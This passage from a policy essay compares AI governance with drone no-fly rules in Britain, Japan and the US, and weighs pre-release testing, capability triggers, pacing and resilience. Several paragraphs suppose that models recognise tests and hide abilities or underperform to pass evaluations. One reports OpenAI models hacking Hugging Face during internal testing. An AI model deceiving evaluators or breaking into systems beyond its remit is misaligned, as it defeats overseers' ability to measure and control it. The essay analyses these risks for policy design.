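A ban can also shorten the first stage of the response lag, because an operator who wants to try a new kind of risky flight has to describe it to the regulator beforehand. With AI, officials may first learn of a new ability from a company's announcement or an accident.

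### People who fly anyway

The argument so far assumes that people obey the ban. In December 2018, reported drone sightings repeatedly closed Gatwick Airport near London and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Flying a drone within one kilometre of the airport boundary was already illegal. On 13 March 2019, twelve weeks after the disruption began, the British government extended the ban to a radius of roughly four to five kilometres around airports, plus strips beyond the ends of the runways.

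The response was quick because officials only had to enlarge an existing ban. The wider zone makes a careless pilot less likely to stray into an aircraft's path, but it would not have stopped somebody willing to ignore the narrower one. Police never charged anyone over the Gatwick sightings.

Japan has a separate Drone Act, which bans flights near important sites such as the Diet and nuclear plants. The Diet passed it in 2016 in response to the rooftop incident, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Police Launch Talks on Stricter Drone Rules* (2025). The Diet added defence sites in 2019 and airports in 2020. The ban covered each site and the area within about 300 metres of it.

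That distance reflected what drones could do in 2016. The National Police Agency explains in its March 2026 impact assessment that popular models could then send video only 200 to 300 metres in a city, so police could expect to find the pilot nearby. The range is now between 500 metres and 10 kilometres, and a drone controlled through the mobile network can fly wherever there is coverage.

Drones have also become faster. Typical models in 2016 had a top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, at which they took about 22 seconds to cross 300 metres. Some foreign models can now fly at 150 kilometres an hour and cover that distance in about 7 seconds, which leaves police very little time to react.

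Kyodo's *Japan enacts tighter drone rules, expanding no-fly zones* reports that an expert panel began reviewing the law on 7 October 2025 and that the Diet widened the radius to about 1,000 metres on 17 June 2026. The change took effect around defence sites on 14 July, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Expansion of flight restriction zones for drones* (2026). A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour crosses the new zone in 24 seconds, so the amendment mostly restored the warning time of 2016. The new rule took effect nine months after the panel's first meeting, which is fairly quick, but drones had been outgrowing the old limit for years. A numerical limit in a ban can go out of date just as a compute threshold can.

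The police also considered asking people not to fly in the wider zone. They rejected this because a request would have no effect on terrorists or other people planning crimes. A determined attacker may ignore a ban too, but a ban keeps law-abiding pilots away, so police can treat a drone that appears without notice as suspicious. They can also legally jam or damage it.

American enforcement shows that drone bans catch careless people as well as dangerous ones. The FAA fined operators and suspended or revoked licences in 2025 for flights near sports events and emergencies, according to AAM Nation's *FAA steps up enforcement against unsafe drone operations* (2026). Skores's *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (2026) describes a man charged after trying to film a church in Houston. These cases show that the authorities find some illegal flights, but not how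 many they miss.

Criminals using AI are harder to stop than criminals using drones. A drone has to approach its target, where police can see it and jam it, but a criminal can run an open-weight model on a private computer without anybody noticing. Drone bans also apply mostly to flights, not sales, so criminals could still buy ordinary drones as their range grew to many times what it had been.

Rules that cover only the use of AI have the same weakness. A ban that applies before release would work better, but only against developers within the government's reach.

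## What would make a guideline regime respond faster?

A guideline regime could respond much faster if officials did most of the work before a new capability appeared. They could test models before release, agree which results will start a review, draft safeguards in advance, and place duties on the few companies that can act on them quickly. Each of these measures exists somewhere, but no government seems to have combined them. Proposals to slow AI development and strengthen society's defences would make it less important for rules to change quickly.

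### Testing models before release

Officials learn about a new capability soonest if their own testers can use the model before the public does. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are standing teams of this kind, and Japan plans a larger role for its own institute. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an American executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability about two months later, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

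These reviews depend on the companies' consent. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that three weeks later, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models, but Meta had not yet signed up.

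Testing just before release is also too late for some dangers. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using it internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains.

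This kind of access helps because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could. In hacking tests, officials should trust a successful attack much more than a failed one, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't complete an attack that is beyond it. An evaluator inside the company can check a failure against the model's training records and its everyday work for staff, which a visiting team with 30 days may never see.

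Evaluators inside a company can still miss problems, as Northern Rock's supervisors did even though they were supposed to watch the bank continuously. A company can also limit what its evaluators see or publish. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is meant to make evaluators less dependent on the company. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal includes penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluators with no financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. These measures would make it riskier to hide a bad result, though they wouldn't guarantee honesty.

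Incident reports can reveal what the tests missed. Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the July hack to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. Benifei, however, complained that the EU had learned of it from a blog post. The United States has also taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, according to Amodei. But incidents can be reported only after something has gone wrong, and often only the company knows that it has.

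### Triggers that start a review

A trigger is an event or measured capability, fixed in advance, that starts a review or imposes a duty. Many companies' safety frameworks contain triggers called if-then commitments, which require the developer to have certain safeguards before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. They are meant to settle what counts as serious before anyone has a launch date to protect. A trigger might have helped Japan respond sooner, since at least 129 days passed there between the draft plan that warned of AI-assisted attacks and the first meeting about a law.

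Leading developers now want governments to adopt triggers. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes capability thresholds that would block a model's training or deployment unless safety and security improve to match. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

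For now, capability triggers operate mainly inside companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Within weeks, it adopted a short wait before using new models to improve later ones. This suggests a trigger can prompt action, but Anthropic chose the threshold, judged whether it had been reached, and decided what to do next.

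A public trigger needs a test that outsiders can run and accept. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework for leaving out most of what such a test requires. The framework describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure capabilities, define thresholds or assess models.

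Some capabilities are also much harder to test than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A trigger for automated research could therefore go off too early if it relied on easily checked tasks. Hacking is easier to test because an attack on a simulated network either succeeds or fails.

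Even a good test will produce false alarms. A model might break into a simulated network only because it saw the solution in training, or because the network had no defenders. Suppose officials test 200 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the test classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so half the alarms will be false. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would also flag about 16 of those dangerous models but only two of the harmless ones. But if officials act only when both tests flag a model, they will miss about four dangerous models instead of two.

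False alarms matter much less if a trigger only opens a review, so an early trigger can be sensitive as long as the review takes little effort. For the 30-step attack discussed earlier, officials could open a review when a model reaches 90 percent success per step, while completed attacks are still rare. They could restrict release only when a model completes the attack more often.

### A stable goal and a changeable annex

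Officials could speed up drafting by keeping the goal in a stable text and putting tests and safeguards in a separate technical annex. When a test is no longer adequate for a more capable model, they would replace that part without reopening the rest. Japan's AI Strategy Team suggested a similar split in 2024, with basic duties in law and the details left to specialised bodies and industry.

This method works in aviation. The EU's aviation safety agency can update how it assesses drone flights without amending the regulation, and Japan's transport ministry created a new category of drone flight in two months by changing its permit criteria. The EU's code of practice plays a similar role in AI. Japan's AI guidelines already have a long appendix, but the ministries have updated it as part of their yearly revision of the whole document, which gives up much of the appendix's flexibility.

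The equivalent in binding law is delegated rule-making, in which a legislature sets the goal and lets an agency change the details. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold this way but apparently hasn't. A trigger would help by requiring the agency to review the details by a fixed date.

Responding faster may mean less scrutiny. Japan allowed less than a week for comments on its revised AI plan. The American framework for testing models is a more extreme case. The White House finalised it in August and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not point out flaws in the tests.

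Officials could publish a test's criteria, the kinds of network it uses and the pass mark, but keep the specific networks secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. In an emergency, a new annex could take effect at once and expire after six months unless officials confirmed it after public comment. American agencies already use "interim final rules", which take effect before officials have considered the public's comments. Companies would still be under an untested rule for a while, and experts' corrections to Japan's draft on AI agents show how much a first draft can get wrong.

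### Duties for a few developers

Adoption is likely to be faster when a duty applies to a few companies with the staff to carry it out. Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill proposed in July that would vary duties with the size of the developer. Neither proposal has become law, but California, New York and Illinois already have laws aimed at frontier developers.

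Officials can contact a handful of developers directly, whereas Japan's ministries are still trying to find out how many businesses read their guidelines. Similar rules in different places also help, because a developer can adapt a safety framework it wrote for one government much faster than it can write a new one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same few measures for frontier developers, including safety frameworks and risk assessments, recur in American state laws and rules abroad.

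However, a narrow rule can miss a dangerous developer. Suppose a company with $300 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget trains a model with ten times the proposed computation threshold and publishes the weights. It would escape Anthropic's proposed duties, and no later order could recall the model. Thresholds based on money spare start-ups from paperwork, but they are a poor measure of danger. A capability trigger that applied regardless of company size would cover this developer if somebody tested its model before release.

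### From a test result to a duty in 46 days

This example combines these measures in a trigger for hacking ability. Suppose the trigger is met when a model with its safeguards switched off breaks into a simulated company network in at least three of ten attempts. All times are illustrative and are counted from when the developer gives evaluators access.

| Step | Days needed | Day completed |
|---|---|---|
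| Evaluators test the model on unpublished networks, and it succeeds in six of ten attempts | 7 | 7 |
| A second team confirms the result on a new network, and temporary limits on access begin | 3 | 10 |
| A review decides whether existing safeguards are enough | 7 | 17 |
| Officials choose measures from a prepared annex and take comments | 14 | 31 |
| The government publishes the duty | 1 | 32 |
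| Developers put the measures in place, and the duty applies | 14 | 46 |

At METR's current doubling time of about 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by about a third in 46 days and 26-fold over the 17-month lag in the earlier example.

Seven days for testing is plausible, since AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release. Fourteen days for choosing measures is much more optimistic, because Japan's officials took 76 days to turn a list of issues into a draft. The fourteen-day deadline could be met only if the annex already contained suitable measures, such as limiting the model to approved security teams, checking customers' identities, or giving software makers time to make repairs.

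The example also shows why 30 days of access would not be enough by itself. If the developer released the model on day 30, the public would have it for 16 days before the duty applied. The temporary limits on day 10 close this gap, but they require either the developer's agreement or a legal power to delay the release, and for an open-weight model that power is essential.

Suppose instead that the model hides its ability and passes the test. The first sign of danger is a break-in 60 days after release, which the developer reports 15 days later. The remaining steps take 39 days, so the duty applies 114 days after release, only about a week before the fastest open models are expected to catch up. Testing before release therefore provides most of the gain in speed, but that gain disappears if models can fool the test.

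### Slowing development

Even a 46-day response is difficult if models improve ever faster. Slowing AI development would give officials more time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one immediately.

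In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In a November essay, he proposed a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop the next one. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

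Under the earlier formula for capability growth during the response lag, doubling capability's doubling time has the same effect as halving the lag, and officials don't have to work any faster.

It is much less clear how much a waiting period would slow growth. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days. A 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for three quarters of that time, but researchers could still use the previous model. The wait would mainly delay each new model's contribution to its successor. It would not reduce misuse of the current model, because the developer could still sell it while it was barred from research.

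Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months at most.

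A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. An American law would remove this disadvantage among American companies, but it could use up much of their lead over Chinese ones. This is the main practical reason supporters of pacing want international coordination, which would probably take longer than any domestic measure.

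David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many companies making small custom models cannot.

The fixed costs are a real concern because they would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.25 percent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 10 percent for one earning $500 million. According to Parekh's summary, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models should be exempt. The concern applies more to a serious challenger, which would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the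 leaders.

The objection that Amodei has a commercial interest is weakest against the waiting period. A wait sets back the company with the best model the most, because that company gives up the most useful research assistant. His commercial interest is a good reason to keep developers from writing the thresholds and choosing the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are unnecessary.

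### Strengthening society's defences

Governments could also accept that some dangerous capabilities will spread and work to limit the harm they cause. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. Protections against hacking would include repairing software faster, separating important networks, and keeping backups that let a hospital keep working during an attack.

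Their argument matters especially for guideline regimes because resilience avoids several of the weaknesses described above. Fixing a flaw protects a hospital whether the attacker uses a closed American model, an open Chinese one or no AI at all. The fix doesn't depend on a capability threshold, and it works even if the developer lied to evaluators. AI can also help find and fix flaws. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh reports that its models did much of the finding.

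But defences take time too, and the strongest evidence is Kapoor and colleagues' own argument that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to replace old computers, train staff and test its backups. Criminals have to organise as well, but they don't need a procurement process, and they can target the slowest hospital. Anthropic could fix thousands of flaws quickly because it has expert staff and its own frontier models, which few town halls have.

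Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as an end in itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying after the July hack that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time "to harden" against new capabilities. But a waiting period without money and staff for repairs would mostly postpone the danger.

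One warning in cryptography came early enough to be useful. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. If the standards need replacing, banks, governments and software makers will probably take years to do it, so they would have to start while the attack is still impractical.
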